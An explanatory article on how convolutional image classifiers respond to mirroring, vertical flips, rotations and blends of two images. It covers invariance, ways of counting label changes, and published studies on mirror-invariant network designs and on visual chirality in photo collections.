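# Testing convolutional image classifiers with flips, blends of two images and other simple transformations

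## The classifier, the transformations and how results are counted

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Engineers usually build one by running a neural network over a large set of labelled photographs and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. They then test it on photographs kept out of training and count how many it labels correctly. Two classifiers with the same test score can behave quite differently when the photographs are mirrored, turned upside down, moved by a pixel or mixed with other photographs. These changes take a line or two of code and require no knowledge of how the network works inside. Researchers have used them for more than a decade to study convolutional networks, one family of classifiers.

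A convolutional network, or CNN, slides small learned filters over an image and combines their responses into a score for each class. According to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), CNNs dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers, an architecture first used for language, took over from 2021. Many of the classic experiments with flips and shifts therefore tested an earlier generation of networks.

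### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Li and colleagues use a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. A filter in the first layer might be a block of 5 by 5 by 3 weights. The network lays this block over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the 75 products plus a constant. Then it moves the block one pixel and repeats the calculation. A block five pixels wide fits into 28 positions along a row of 32, so the filter produces a grid of 28 by 28 numbers, called its activation map, with high values where the patch matched the filter well. Six filters produce six maps. The network sets every negative value in them to zero, and the next layer runs its own filters over the stack.

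Training sets the weights of these filters, so nobody designs them by hand. First-layer filters often respond to edges at a particular angle or to colour contrasts, while deeper ones tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

A stack of small filters takes in the whole picture only slowly. Ten layers of 3-by-3 filters, moved one pixel at a time, connect each output number to a patch just 21 pixels wide. Most CNNs therefore shrink their maps along the way, either by moving the filter two pixels at a time or by pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small block, here 2 by 2:

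```
1 1 2 4
5 6 7 8    ->    6 8
3 2 1 0          3 4
1 2 3 4
```

The last layers take weighted sums of the remaining values and produce one raw score per class, called the logit. The class with the highest logit is the label. To report probabilities as well, the network raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Logits of 4.0 for cat, 3.5 for dog and -1.0 for truck become 62%, 38% and under 1%, and the label is "cat". If the cat logit were 3.4, the label would be "dog". A standard classifier assigns a label to any grid of numbers of the right size, even one that no camera could have produced.

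### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Most of the test images come from two collections of photographs. ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million labelled images, but classifier experiments mostly use a subset that its makers prepared for a yearly competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that from 2012 on this subset has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The pictures come from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers voted on whether each one showed the intended class. The organisers checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

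The organisers do not release the labels of the 100,000 test images, so researchers usually report results on the 50,000 validation images, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) still does so. Some classes are very similar (120 of them are dog breeds), so a changed prediction may only be a confusion between two similar animals. Each image also has exactly one official label, although the organisers told their workers to accept cluttered scenes with several objects. If a photograph labelled "keyboard" also shows a mug, and mirroring it changes the top answer from "keyboard" to "mug", the new answer is counted as an error, though a person might not consider it wrong.

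CIFAR-10 is much smaller and simpler. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They do not overlap. "Truck" covers only big trucks, and pickups belong to no class. Shifting an image of this size by one pixel moves it by about 3% of its width.

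### Flips and blends as operations on the pixels

A horizontal flip reverses the order of the pixels in every row, which gives the mirror image. A vertical flip reverses the order of the rows.

```
original     horizontal flip     vertical flip
1 2 3        3 2 1               4 5 6
4 5 6        6 5 4               1 2 3
```

A vertical flip differs from rotating the photograph 180 degrees, which would give 6 5 4 over 3 2 1. Flipping that result horizontally gives the vertical flip. In a colour picture, a flip rearranges the red, green and blue grids in the same way. Both flips move pixels without changing their values.

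A blend changes the values of pixels but not their positions. It is the pixel-by-pixel weighted average of two images of the same size, x(t) = (1 - t)x0 + t x1, where t runs from 0 (only the first image, x0) to 1 (only the second, x1).

```
x0           x1           t = 0.25     t = 0.5
0   100      100 100      25  100      50  100
200 40       0   240      150 90       100 140
```

At t = 0.5 the result looks like a double exposure, with both pictures equally faint.

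### Invariance, equivariance and decision regions

A network is invariant to a transformation if its output stays the same when the input is transformed. Equivariance is the looser property that the output changes in a matching way. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, give the definition that the experiments need. Let φ(x) be the numbers that a network, or some layer of it, computes from image x, and let g be a transformation. The layer is equivariant to g if there is a single map M_g, the same for every image, with φ(gx) ≈ M_g φ(x). Invariance is the special case in which M_g does nothing. Lenc and Vedaldi also want M_g to be simple, such as a linear map. Otherwise, any layer from which the image could be reconstructed exactly would count as equivariant, because M_g could reconstruct the image, transform it and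 apply the layer again.

Their clearest case of equivariance to a flip is the histogram of oriented gradients, an older, hand-designed description of images. It divides the picture into cells and counts the edges at each angle within every cell. Mirroring the picture swaps the cells from left to right and, inside each cell, swaps the counts for edges leaning left and edges leaning right. The mirrored picture therefore has the same numbers in a predictable new order.

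For convolution the natural example is a shift. Take a filter with the two weights -1 and +1, which subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and so responds to a step from dark to bright, and then pool the output in pairs:

```
                 pixels        filter output    pooled
original         0 0 9 9 9     0 9 0 0          9 0
shifted right    0 0 0 9 9     0 0 9 0          0 9
shifted left     0 9 9 9 9     9 0 0 0          9 0
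```

When the step moves, the filter's response moves by the same number of pixels. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) confirms this for convolution and for pooling at every pixel position, apart from edge effects. When pooling advances two pixels at a time, the shift to the left leaves the pooled numbers unchanged, but the shift to the right moves them by a whole cell. Li and colleagues credit pooling with invariance to small shifts, which holds in the third row but not in the second. Pooling therefore does not guarantee this invariance, as *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) states. CNNs generally lack even equivariance to transformations other than shifts, as *SO(2) and O(2) Equivariance in Image Recognition with Bessel-Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes. For example, nothing forces a learned filter to have a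 mirror-image partner.

Training may supply what the architecture does not. Data augmentation means training on transformed copies of the training images with their labels unchanged. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) counts the horizontal flip among the earliest and most widely used kinds of augmentation, and its standard recipe flips each image with 50% probability. Augmentation can reduce errors substantially. An early CNN of Krizhevsky's misclassified 18% of the CIFAR-10 test images without it and 11% with it. Training on flipped images also affects what a flip test measures, because the test then uses a transformation the network was trained on.

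A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier assigns one of ten labels to every point in that space. All the points labeled "cat" make up the decision region for cat, and the edge of that region is the decision boundary. Flipping an image often moves it a long way in this space, because most pixels change value even though a person barely notices a difference. The blends of two photographs lie on the straight line between their two points. An experimenter can record which regions the line passes through by classifying blends at many small steps of t.

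### When a transformed image has a right answer

A transformation is label-preserving if a person would still give the changed image the same class. Accuracy is meaningful only for these transformations, because an answer can't be marked wrong unless there is a correct one to compare it with.

A horizontal flip is usually a fair test for photographs of animals and vehicles, since a mirrored cat is still a cat. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) describes flips as unsafe for pictures of digits and text, and warns that large rotations can turn a 6 into a 9. Whether a flip is a fair test therefore depends on the dataset and sometimes on the class. Vertical flips need more caution. *Dive into Deep Learning* supports one only for its example picture, a cat, and the survey describes horizontal flips as more common in computer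 vision.

In a blend of a cat and a truck, anyone would still say "cat" at t = 0.02, but at the midpoint the two are equally faint and there is no agreed label. Such an image could hardly have been included in CIFAR-10, since *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) gives the criteria for inclusion as one dominant object that is easy to identify. The classifier still returns one of its ten labels. An experimenter can record where the label changes and whether a third label, such as "frog", appears in between, but has no grounds for scoring the midpoint as right or wrong. If the classifier gets both end points right, the label has to change somewhere between them, so the change itself is not an error.

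### Three ways of counting

Experiments with transformed images use three measures that are easy to confuse. Accuracy after the transformation is the share of transformed images that the classifier labels correctly. The label change rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes after the transformation, whether or not either prediction is right. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every transformation in a specified set, called the perturbation set.

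Suppose that a classifier gets 80 of 100 photographs right, and that it also gets 80 right after a horizontal flip, but not the same 80:

| | Right after flip | Wrong after flip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before flip | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong before flip | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% both before and after the flip, but ten images went from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right, so correctness changed on 20 images. The label change rate is at least 20% and may be as high as 30%, because the ten images that were wrong both times could have gone from one wrong label to another. If the perturbation set consists of the original and its mirror image, worst-case accuracy is 70%. Two accuracies of 80% are compatible with any worst-case accuracy from 60% to 80% and any label change rate from 0% to 40%, so neither figure can be worked out from the accuracies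 alone.

The label change rate needs no correct labels, so it also works on blends and unlabelled photographs. A low rate doesn't prove that a classifier is good, since a program that answers "truck" to everything has a rate of zero. A high rate can exaggerate how much the classifier's output changes, since a slight change to the image can reverse a near tie between two classes, like the cat and dog logits above. For this reason, *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), which calls the label change rate "P(Top-1 change)", also reports the average change in the probability of the top class. In the cat and dog example, the drop in the cat logit from 4.0 to 3.4 lowers the probability of "cat" from 62% to 47%.

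Worst-case accuracy depends on the perturbation set. Adding the vertical flip to the pair above could lower the 70% or leave it unchanged, but could not raise it. With two or three versions of each image, an experimenter can try them all. When the set contains every change too faint for a person to notice, there are too many to try, so the experimenter has to search for one that causes an error.

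Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) carried out such a search in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and named the results "adversarial examples", meaning inputs chosen to make a classifier wrong although a person would see no reason for the label to change. For a given image and wrong label, they used an optimisation method to look for the smallest pixel change that would produce that label. On AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, they found changes so slight that the altered photographs were hard to tell from the originals. In the examples they printed, the network labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". In a comparison on handwritten digits, with simpler, non-convolutional networks, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of the answers right, whereas searched changes about one-sixteenth as large left none right. Szegedy and colleagues describe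 adversarial examples as "pockets" in the space of images that random sampling near a photograph is unlikely to hit. A flip test tries only one predetermined change per photograph, so a network can pass it on every image and still have such a pocket close to each of them.

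## Mirroring photographs left to right

A convolutional network can score a photograph of a truck and its mirror image differently, and a row of four pixels is enough to see why. Take the filter [-1, 0, 1], which subtracts the pixel on its left from the pixel on its right and so responds to a step from dark to bright. Slide it along the row 0 0 1 1, and then along the mirror image of that row. Then set negative values to zero, a step that engineers call ReLU (for "rectified linear unit"), and pool what remains by adding it up:

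```
            pixels      filter output    after ReLU    sum
original    0 0 1 1      1  1            1 1           2
mirrored    1 1 0 0     -1 -1            0 0           0
```

Before the ReLU, the two outputs have the same size and opposite signs, so no information is lost. The ReLU then sets the negative output to zero, and the pooled response falls from 2 to 0. If that response enters the truck logit with a weight of 0.5, mirroring the picture lowers the logit by 1. In the earlier cat and dog example, a drop of 0.6 was enough to change the label. Mirroring can remove such a response, whereas shifting the picture only moves it, apart from edge effects.

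There are two ways to prevent this. One is to use a filter that is its own mirror image. The filter [1, 2, 1] gives 1 and 3 on the original row and 3 and 1 on the mirrored row, which add up to 4 in both cases. The other is to keep [-1, 0, 1] and add a partner, [1, 0, -1]. The pooled responses of the pair are 2 and 0 on the original row, and 0 and 2 on the mirrored row. If the next layer multiplies both by 0.5, the total is 1 for either row. If it multiplies the first by 0.5 and the partner by 0.1, the totals are 1 and 0.2, so they differ again. A partner filter therefore only helps if the weights applied to the pair's responses match too, and in a deep network this has to hold at every layer.

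Ordinary training enforces neither arrangement. Flip augmentation pushes the weights toward mirror invariance but doesn't guarantee it on a new photograph, so researchers have to measure how close a trained network comes.

### Measurements on mirrored photographs

Henderson and Izquierdo (2018), in *Reflection Invariance*, gave pictures of landmarks and their mirror images to recognition systems that anyone could try online. One of these, the Wolfram Language Image Identification Project, received four pictures at two sizes each:

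| Picture | Size in pixels | Label for original | Label for mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock arch | 550 × 412 | arch | arch |
| Rock arch | 244 × 183 | broken arch | arch |
| Palace of Westminster | 736 × 490 | fire truck | fire truck |
| Palace of Westminster | 275 × 183 | building | building |
| Tower Bridge | 607 × 338 | bascule | church |
| Tower Bridge | 329 × 183 | church | church |
| London skyline | 4370 × 2383 | oil refinery | industrial park |
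| London skyline | 336 × 183 | oil refinery | oil refinery |

Mirroring changed the label in three of the eight pairs. The label for Tower Bridge, a bascule bridge, changed to "church". The classifier wrongly labelled the Palace of Westminster a fire truck in both orientations. Shrinking the picture changed the label more often than mirroring did, in five of eight comparisons. A second system, which recognised types of scene, kept the same top category for each of the four pictures it received, and the probability of that category changed by at most 0.06.

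A third system estimated lower ages for the mirror images of both Alan Turing and Prince Charles. The box it drew around the face also changed size, by five pixels each way for Turing and one for Charles. Henderson and Izquierdo therefore suspect that the difference comes from the face detector, which runs before the age estimate. A mirror test on the final output of a system with several stages doesn't show which stage caused the change.

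Some of the differences came from rounding rather than from learned filters. A standard blurring function gave slightly different results for many pictures and their mirror images when it calculated with 32-bit numbers, and identical results with 64-bit numbers. Computers round off as they add, and mirroring a picture reverses the order of the additions, which can change the total. Differences this small could change a label only when two classes are almost tied.

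Eight pairs show that labels can change, but are far too few to estimate how often. Sun and Lampert (2018), in *KS(conf)*, used 100,000 ImageNet test photographs and five networks: MobileNet25, SqueezeNet, ResNet50, VGG19 and NASNetAlarge. They were designing an alarm for unattended cameras. It should go off when the pictures no longer resemble those the network was built for, for example because someone has mounted the camera upside down.

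The alarm uses only the network's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its top class. Sun and Lampert first record the confidences on 50,000 normal photographs. For each new batch, they calculate the share of pictures below every confidence level, compare it with the share for the normal photographs, and take the largest gap. This is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. If the operator accepts a false alarm on 1% of normal batches, a gap of about 5 percentage points sets off the alarm for a batch of 1,000 pictures, and a gap of 1.6 points does so for a batch of 10,000.

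Horizontal flips were not detectable on any of the five networks, although vertical flips and rotations by 90, 180 or 270 degrees were easy to detect on all of them. Sun and Lampert conclude that the networks are invariant to horizontal flips, probably because of flip augmentation.

It is doubtful that the test can support this conclusion, because it compares whole batches and never checks whether a particular photograph kept its label. If mirroring lowers the confidence on one photograph from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises it on another from 0.6 to 0.9, the batch as a whole looks unchanged. Even a network with no mirror invariance could pass if the collection contains as many trucks facing left as facing right, and likewise for everything else in it. The mirrored collection is then statistically the same as the original, so any network will produce the same spread of confidences on both. This argument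 doesn't apply to vertical flips, because upside-down trucks are rare in photographs. The result is compatible with mirror invariance, but the rate at which mirroring changes labels would be much better evidence. Sun and Lampert themselves advise users to check each network before relying on it.

Bhattacharya, Mattheakis and Protopapas (2021), in *Encoding Involutory Invariances in Neural Networks*, trained a small CNN to recognise 15 people from the Yale face dataset, which has 165 greyscale photographs. They then counted the photographs for which the predicted person changed after mirroring. In one example, the prediction changed from person 1 to person 5.

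| Network | Label changes, training photographs | Label changes, validation photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 40.8% | 48.9% |
| Ordinary CNN with flip augmentation | 14.17% | 31.11% |
| CNN with mirror-invariant first layer | 0% | 0% |

Augmentation greatly reduced the number of label changes but left many. About one in seven training photographs still changed label, even though the network had processed them in both orientations. The percentages are consistent with a split into 120 training and 45 validation photographs, so 31.11% means 14 validation photographs, and one more or less would move the figure by over two points. The ordinary network also classified only 77.8% of the validation photographs correctly. ImageNet has more than 10,000 times as many training photographs, so a network trained on it would very likely show fewer changes. Still, the Yale figures show that flip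 augmentation alone doesn't ensure mirror invariance.

### Building the invariance into the network

The zeros in the last row of that table come from the network's design and would be zeros for any photograph. Several designs guarantee these zeros, and they differ in how much information about left and right they discard.

The simplest approach is to make every filter, or kernel, its own mirror image, as Dudar and Semenov (2018) do in *Use of symmetric kernels for convolutional neural networks*. A one-dimensional filter of width three then has weights (a, b, a), and its output at position i is a(x_{i-1} + x_{i+1}) + b x_i. Swapping the left and right neighbours doesn't change this sum. Mirroring the row therefore only reverses the order of the outputs, so the layer is equivariant to the flip.

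The rest of the network has to preserve this property. A ReLU does, because it treats each number separately. Pooling in blocks does if the blocks fill the row exactly. With blocks of two in a row of five numbers, the last number is left over, and mirroring changes which number that is. The final layers can also break the property. If they give every position in the last map its own weight, a reversed map produces a different score. Dudar and Semenov therefore end with global pooling, which reduces each map to a single number, so every class gets exactly the same probability for a photograph and its mirror image.

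One experiment on CIFAR-10 used symmetric filters in a small version of DenseNet, a CNN in which later layers also receive the outputs of earlier ones. Symmetric filters have fewer independent weights, so the number of weights to train fell from 95,520 to 62,280. Test accuracy rose from 68.92% to 69.72%, a gain of 80 images in 10,000, but the test loss, which also takes the predicted probabilities into account, worsened from 1.17 to 1.33. Both accuracies are low for CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky's early CNN reached 82% without augmentation), so the experiment provides little evidence about whether symmetric filters would help or hurt a strong network.

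A drawback of symmetric filters is that they give the same response when centred on a stroke that leans left as on one that leans right. Dudar and Semenov also tried filters with more symmetry, and accuracy fell to 65.54% when they added top-to-bottom symmetry and to 54.25% for the most symmetric filters. They attribute this to losing information about the direction of edges and how edges with different directions fit together.

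The face network of Bhattacharya and colleagues uses ordinary filters, and only its first layer differs from that of a standard network. That layer runs each filter over the photograph and over its mirror image, applies the ReLU to both results, and adds them. With the filter [-1, 0, 1] and the row from the first example, this gives [1, 1] + [0, 0] for the original row and [0, 0] + [1, 1] for the mirrored one. Both sums are [1, 1], so the later layers receive the same numbers either way and need no changes.

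The drawback is that the layer adds responses from the left half of the picture to responses from the right half. This does little harm when the picture is a centred face. On the Yale photographs, the invariant and ordinary networks both classified 77.8% of the validation set correctly. On a larger set of 2,500 faces, the invariant network scored 93.9% and the ordinary one 96.0%. Bhattacharya and colleagues don't recommend the method for collections such as CIFAR-100, whose classes ("cloud" and "sea", for example) share no consistent symmetry.

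Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025), in *Flopping for FLOPs*, found a way to keep the information about direction and save computation. ("Flopping" is a printer's term for mirroring, and FLOPs are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a network performs.) Any filter is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric one. For example, [0, 1, 2] is [1, 1, 1] plus [-1, 0, 1]. Mirroring the picture mirrors the output of both filters, and the antisymmetric filter's output also changes sign, as in the first example. In their networks, half of the features are only mirrored and half also change sign, and every layer keeps the two kinds apart.

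Separating the features that mirroring leaves unchanged from those that change sign reduces computation. Suppose u = 3 is of the first kind and v = 1 is of the second. A layer that added them would get 4 for the photograph and 2 for its mirror image, which is neither the same number nor its negative. The weights that connect the two kinds therefore have to be zero. Turning four numbers into four others normally takes 16 multiplications, but with two separate groups of two it takes only 8.

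A ReLU applied directly to v would destroy the negative values, as it did at the start of this section. Bökman and colleagues avoid this by applying the nonlinear function σ to sums and differences:

```
s = σ((u + v)/√2)        new u = (s + t)/√2
t = σ((u - v)/√2)        new v = (s - t)/√2
```

Mirroring replaces v with -v, which exchanges s and t. This leaves the new u unchanged and flips the sign of the new v, as with the original u and v. The final classifier receives only u features, so the label change rate under mirroring is zero.

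They built such versions of several recent architectures and trained them on ImageNet. ConvNeXt is a modern CNN, and ViT-H is a large vision transformer. In each cell the ordinary network comes first and the mirror-equivariant one second:

| Network | Accuracy | Billion operations per image | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 79.7% / 76.8% | 4.3 / 2.3 | 9,649 / 7,851 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 82.0% / 81.3% | 17.0 / 8.6 | 3,890 / 4,094 |
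| ConvNeXt-L | 82.6% / 82.6% | 60.0 / 30.3 | 1,284 / 1,527 |
| ViT-H | 84.6% / 84.4% | 168.0 / 87.3 | 431 / 501 |

At the largest size, the CNN loses no accuracy and needs half the operations. The gain in speed is smaller, 19% for ConvNeXt-L, and the small ConvNeXt becomes slower, because existing software is not optimised for these layers. The small network also loses almost three points of accuracy. The new versions have about half as many weights as the originals, and Bökman and colleagues think that training recipes designed for the originals may be too restrictive for them. They trained each network once and took most of the comparison figures from earlier papers, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

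Earlier studies found that ordinary networks become approximately equivariant when they train on mirrored data, which seems to make special layers unnecessary. Bökman and colleagues reply that if networks become equivariant anyway, one may as well build the property in and save computation. They concede that an equal split between the two kinds of feature may not be best, since ordinary classifiers often learn more invariant features. Their comparison covers accuracy and speed but does not cover how often an ordinary ConvNeXt changes its label when a photograph is mirrored.

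### Telling a photograph from its mirror image

Flip augmentation and built-in invariance both treat a photograph and its mirror image as interchangeable. *Visual Chirality* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) tested how far that is true of real collections. An object is chiral if, like a left shoe, it can't be turned to match its mirror image. The paper extends this idea to collections of images. If D(x) is the probability of image x in a collection and T is the horizontal flip, the collection has no visual chirality when D(x) = D(Tx) for every image. This can hold even if the objects in the images are chiral. Hands are chiral, but photographs show left and right hands about equally often, so a mirrored photograph of a hand looks normal. Conversely, a symmetrical object can make a collection chiral if people always photograph it from the same side.

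To measure this, they trained a ResNet-50 to decide whether a photograph had been mirrored. The training material was a set of 700,000 Instagram photographs of people, less 5,000 for the final test. Each photograph appeared twice, once as it was and once mirrored, with the labels "not flipped" and "flipped". Guessing would give 50%. They repeated the experiment with FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 high-quality portraits, and tried the trained networks on photographs from other sources without further training:

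| Training photographs | Preparation | Accuracy, same collection | Accuracy, other collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | resized | 92% | 57% (Flickr) |
| Instagram | random crops | 80% | 59% (Flickr) |
| Instagram, without text | random crops | 74% | 55% (Flickr) |
| FFHQ portraits | resized, then random crops | 81% | 60% (LFW faces) |

The 92% figure was misleading. Lin and colleagues made heat maps of the regions that contributed most to each answer, and these often highlighted corners of the picture that contained nothing of interest. They traced this to the way cameras and software process images.

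Demosaicing and JPEG compression both matter here. Most camera sensors record only one colour at each pixel, in a repeating 2 by 2 pattern, and demosaicing fills in the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. JPEG compression then divides the picture into blocks, starting from the left. If the width is not a multiple of 16, an incomplete block remains at the right edge, and mirroring moves it to the left.

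A step leaves a trace if mirroring the picture before the step gives a different result from mirroring it afterward. The order makes no difference for demosaicing if the width is an odd number of pixels, or for JPEG if the width is a multiple of 16. No width meets both conditions, so the two steps together always leave a trace.

Lin and colleagues confirmed this with images of random noise. They made the images 99, 100 or 112 pixels wide, applied one or both steps, and trained a new network for each case to tell mirrored images from originals. The networks were almost always right when the theory predicted a trace, and never did better than 50% when it predicted none. Random cropping removed the trace of either step alone. When both steps were applied, a network still reached 100% on random crops, using a pattern that people can't see.

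Cropping lowered the Instagram figure to 80% but may not have removed every artefact. The network in this experiment started from weights trained on ImageNet, which made it more likely to use objects, but some of the heat maps still concentrated on sharp edges. Lin and colleagues suspect that processing contributed to this too. The same traces are present in any flip test on JPEG photographs, so a mirrored file differs slightly from the one a camera would have produced from a mirrored scene.

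The strongest cue in the pictures themselves was text, on clothes or in the background. It hid the other cues, so Lin and colleagues used a text detector to remove photographs with writing and trained the classifier again. They then sorted the remaining photographs into 500 groups according to the features in the region that best revealed whether the photograph was mirrored. Some groups were easy to interpret. They showed watches, which people usually wear on the left wrist; shirts, which tend to button on a consistent side; shirt pockets; and phones, which people hold in a particular way when they photograph themselves in a mirror.

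Faces were harder to explain, and Lin and colleagues offer two preliminary hypotheses, hair parting and gaze direction. In a sample of the portraits with a visible parting, about twice as many people parted their hair from left to right as from right to left, and more than two thirds of the people in the portraits looked towards the left. Accuracy fell from 81% on the FFHQ portraits to 60% on another set of faces, which suggests that part of the signal was specific to FFHQ, although the second set also had a much lower resolution.

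An ordinary image classifier can safely ignore most of these cues, because a shirt is still a shirt whichever side it buttons on. On the more general Flickr photographs, which include landscapes and close-ups, the detectors did only a little better than chance. This fits the suspicion, raised above about the confidence test, that a mirrored batch of general photographs is statistically very similar to the original batch.

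### Labels that depend on left and right

Mirroring often changes a letter's label, turning b into d and p into q. Among the digits, 0 and 8 stay the same, but a mirrored 3 or 7 is no longer a proper digit. A 6 becomes a 9 only after both a horizontal and a vertical flip, which is why Dudar and Semenov rule out their more symmetric filters for handwritten digits. Mirroring also turns a "turn left" road sign into a "turn right" sign. Sun and Lampert warn that a mirror-invariant network may be hard to adapt to tasks such as deciding whether a person is left-handed or right-handed.

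Built-in invariance is a more serious problem than flip augmentation when mirroring changes an image's correct label. A network trained with flip augmentation can still learn to tell b from d if engineers later train it on correctly labelled letters without flips. A network with symmetric filters and global pooling gives an image and its exact mirror image the same scores, whatever data it was trained on.

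Augmentation could do less obvious harm by raising average accuracy while lowering it for certain classes. Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, looked for this in ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They mainly studied random cropping. They cut away a growing share of each training image, enlarged the rest to the original size, and recorded the test accuracy for every class. They did this with and without random horizontal flips, and averaged four training runs for each setting.

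Cropping hurt some classes much sooner than others. A coat without its edges looks like several other garments, and with flips switched on, accuracy for "Coat" began to fall from 86% when the crops removed 10% of the image and was close to zero at 43%. Accuracy for "Sandal" peaked at 99.4% with 36% removed.

Flips had a much smaller effect. Average accuracy was slightly higher with them on all three collections, but accuracy generally began to fall with slightly less cropping, both for single classes and overall. Accuracy for "Sandal" peaked with 36% of the image removed with flips and 40% without them. Angelakis and Rass conclude that flips add to the effect of cropping and make the class-specific losses begin with less of it. The evidence is thin, because they increased the cropping in steps of 3 or 4 percentage points, so the peak for "Sandal" moved by a single step. They attribute the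 losses to cropping, which removes the parts that identify a garment, and they name no class that loses accuracy from mirroring alone.

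## Turning photographs upside down

Trucks face both left and right in photographs but rarely appear upside down, so a network trained on photographs sees many horizontally flipped views and almost no vertically flipped ones. Flip augmentation usually widens this gap because the standard recipe flips images only horizontally.

The order of parts from top to bottom helps to identify an object in an upright photograph, so treating up and down differently can also be useful in training. A filter that responds to a bright area above a dark one, such as sky above a roof, may have a partner that responds to dark above bright. If the first pattern is more typical of trucks, training might give it more weight in the truck logit, and turning the photograph upside down would then lower that logit. Flip augmentation pushes left-right partners toward equal weights, but nothing does the same for this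 pair. Making their weights equal could even hurt performance, as top-to-bottom symmetric filters did in Dudar and Semenov's work.

### Vertical flips and half turns

Many experiments rotate photographs instead of flipping them vertically, but results from one test carry over to the other if the network is mirror-invariant. Write H for the horizontal flip, V for the vertical flip and R for the half turn. Since a vertical flip is a half turn followed by a horizontal flip, Vx = H(Rx) for any photograph x. If f(z) stands for the network's scores on picture z, mirror invariance means that f(Hz) = f(z) for every z. Putting Rx in place of z gives

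```
f(Vx) = f(H(Rx)) = f(Rx)
```

A vertically flipped photograph is the mirror image of the half-turned one, so a mirror-invariant network gives both the same scores and is equally accurate on both. This holds exactly for networks with built-in mirror invariance. It holds only roughly for a network that learned the invariance from flip augmentation, because that network was trained on upright pictures and the result depends on invariance for upside-down ones. If mirroring changes the predicted label of 5% of half-turned photographs, the labels for the vertical flip and the half turn differ on that same 5%, so the two accuracies can differ by at most five percentage points.

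### Accuracy at different angles

In *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Regarding Transformed Input Images*, Timme, Kerdels and Peters (2020) rotated about 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs, 50 from each of 200 classes. They tested three CNNs on the rotated photographs. The networks, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNeXt50, had been trained with random crops and horizontal flips but without rotations. On upright photographs, the networks scored 59%, 73% and 78%, in that order.

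The photographs were rotated in steps of 30 degrees, and the empty corners were filled with black. The worst angles were around -120 and 150 degrees, where AlexNet lost 39 percentage points of accuracy and VGG19 lost 55. That left AlexNet at about 20% and VGG19 at about 18%, although VGG19 was more accurate on upright photographs. Both networks were more accurate on fully upside-down photographs (180 degrees) than at the neighbouring angles, though still less accurate than on upright ones. There were similar peaks at 90 and -90 degrees.

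Rotating a square picture leaves black corners except at quarter and half turns, but this can't be the whole cause of the peaks at those angles. When Timme and colleagues painted the background behind each object black before rotating the picture, which keeps the amount of black nearly constant at every angle, the peaks remained. Two other differences might matter. Quarter and half turns only move pixels to new positions, whereas other angles require the computer to approximate the picture on a new grid. Quarter and half turns also keep horizontal and vertical edges horizontal or vertical, and photographs of buildings and furniture have many such edges. The experiment doesn't separate these two possibilities.

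In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) turned ImageNet photographs by random multiples of 45 degrees. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 49.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and from 79.4% to 58.8% for a vision transformer. One of the eight possible turns leaves the photograph upright, so the ResNet-50's accuracy on the other seven must average about 45%. These averages include the difficult diagonal angles, so the loss from a half turn alone may be smaller. It is probably not negligible, since Sun and Lampert's confidence test easily detected half turns.

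### Distances inside the network

A transformation can greatly change a network's internal responses without changing the label it predicts, so accuracy alone doesn't measure the transformation's full effect. Vision scientists have an index that directly compares the effects of left-right and top-bottom flips. It is based on the observation that people see a picture as more similar to its left-right mirror image than to its top-bottom one. Recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys show the same pattern.

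Let d_H be the distance between a network's responses to a picture and to its horizontal flip, and d_V the distance for the vertical flip. The mirror-confusion index is

```
(d_V - d_H) / (d_V + d_H)
```

Distances of 3 for the vertical flip and 2 for the horizontal one give 1/5, or 0.2. The index is 0 if the two flips are equally far away. A network that is exactly mirror-invariant but reacts to vertical flips has d_H = 0 and scores 1, the maximum. (The papers that use the index name each flip after the axis of reflection, so what they call a vertical mirror image is a horizontal flip here.)

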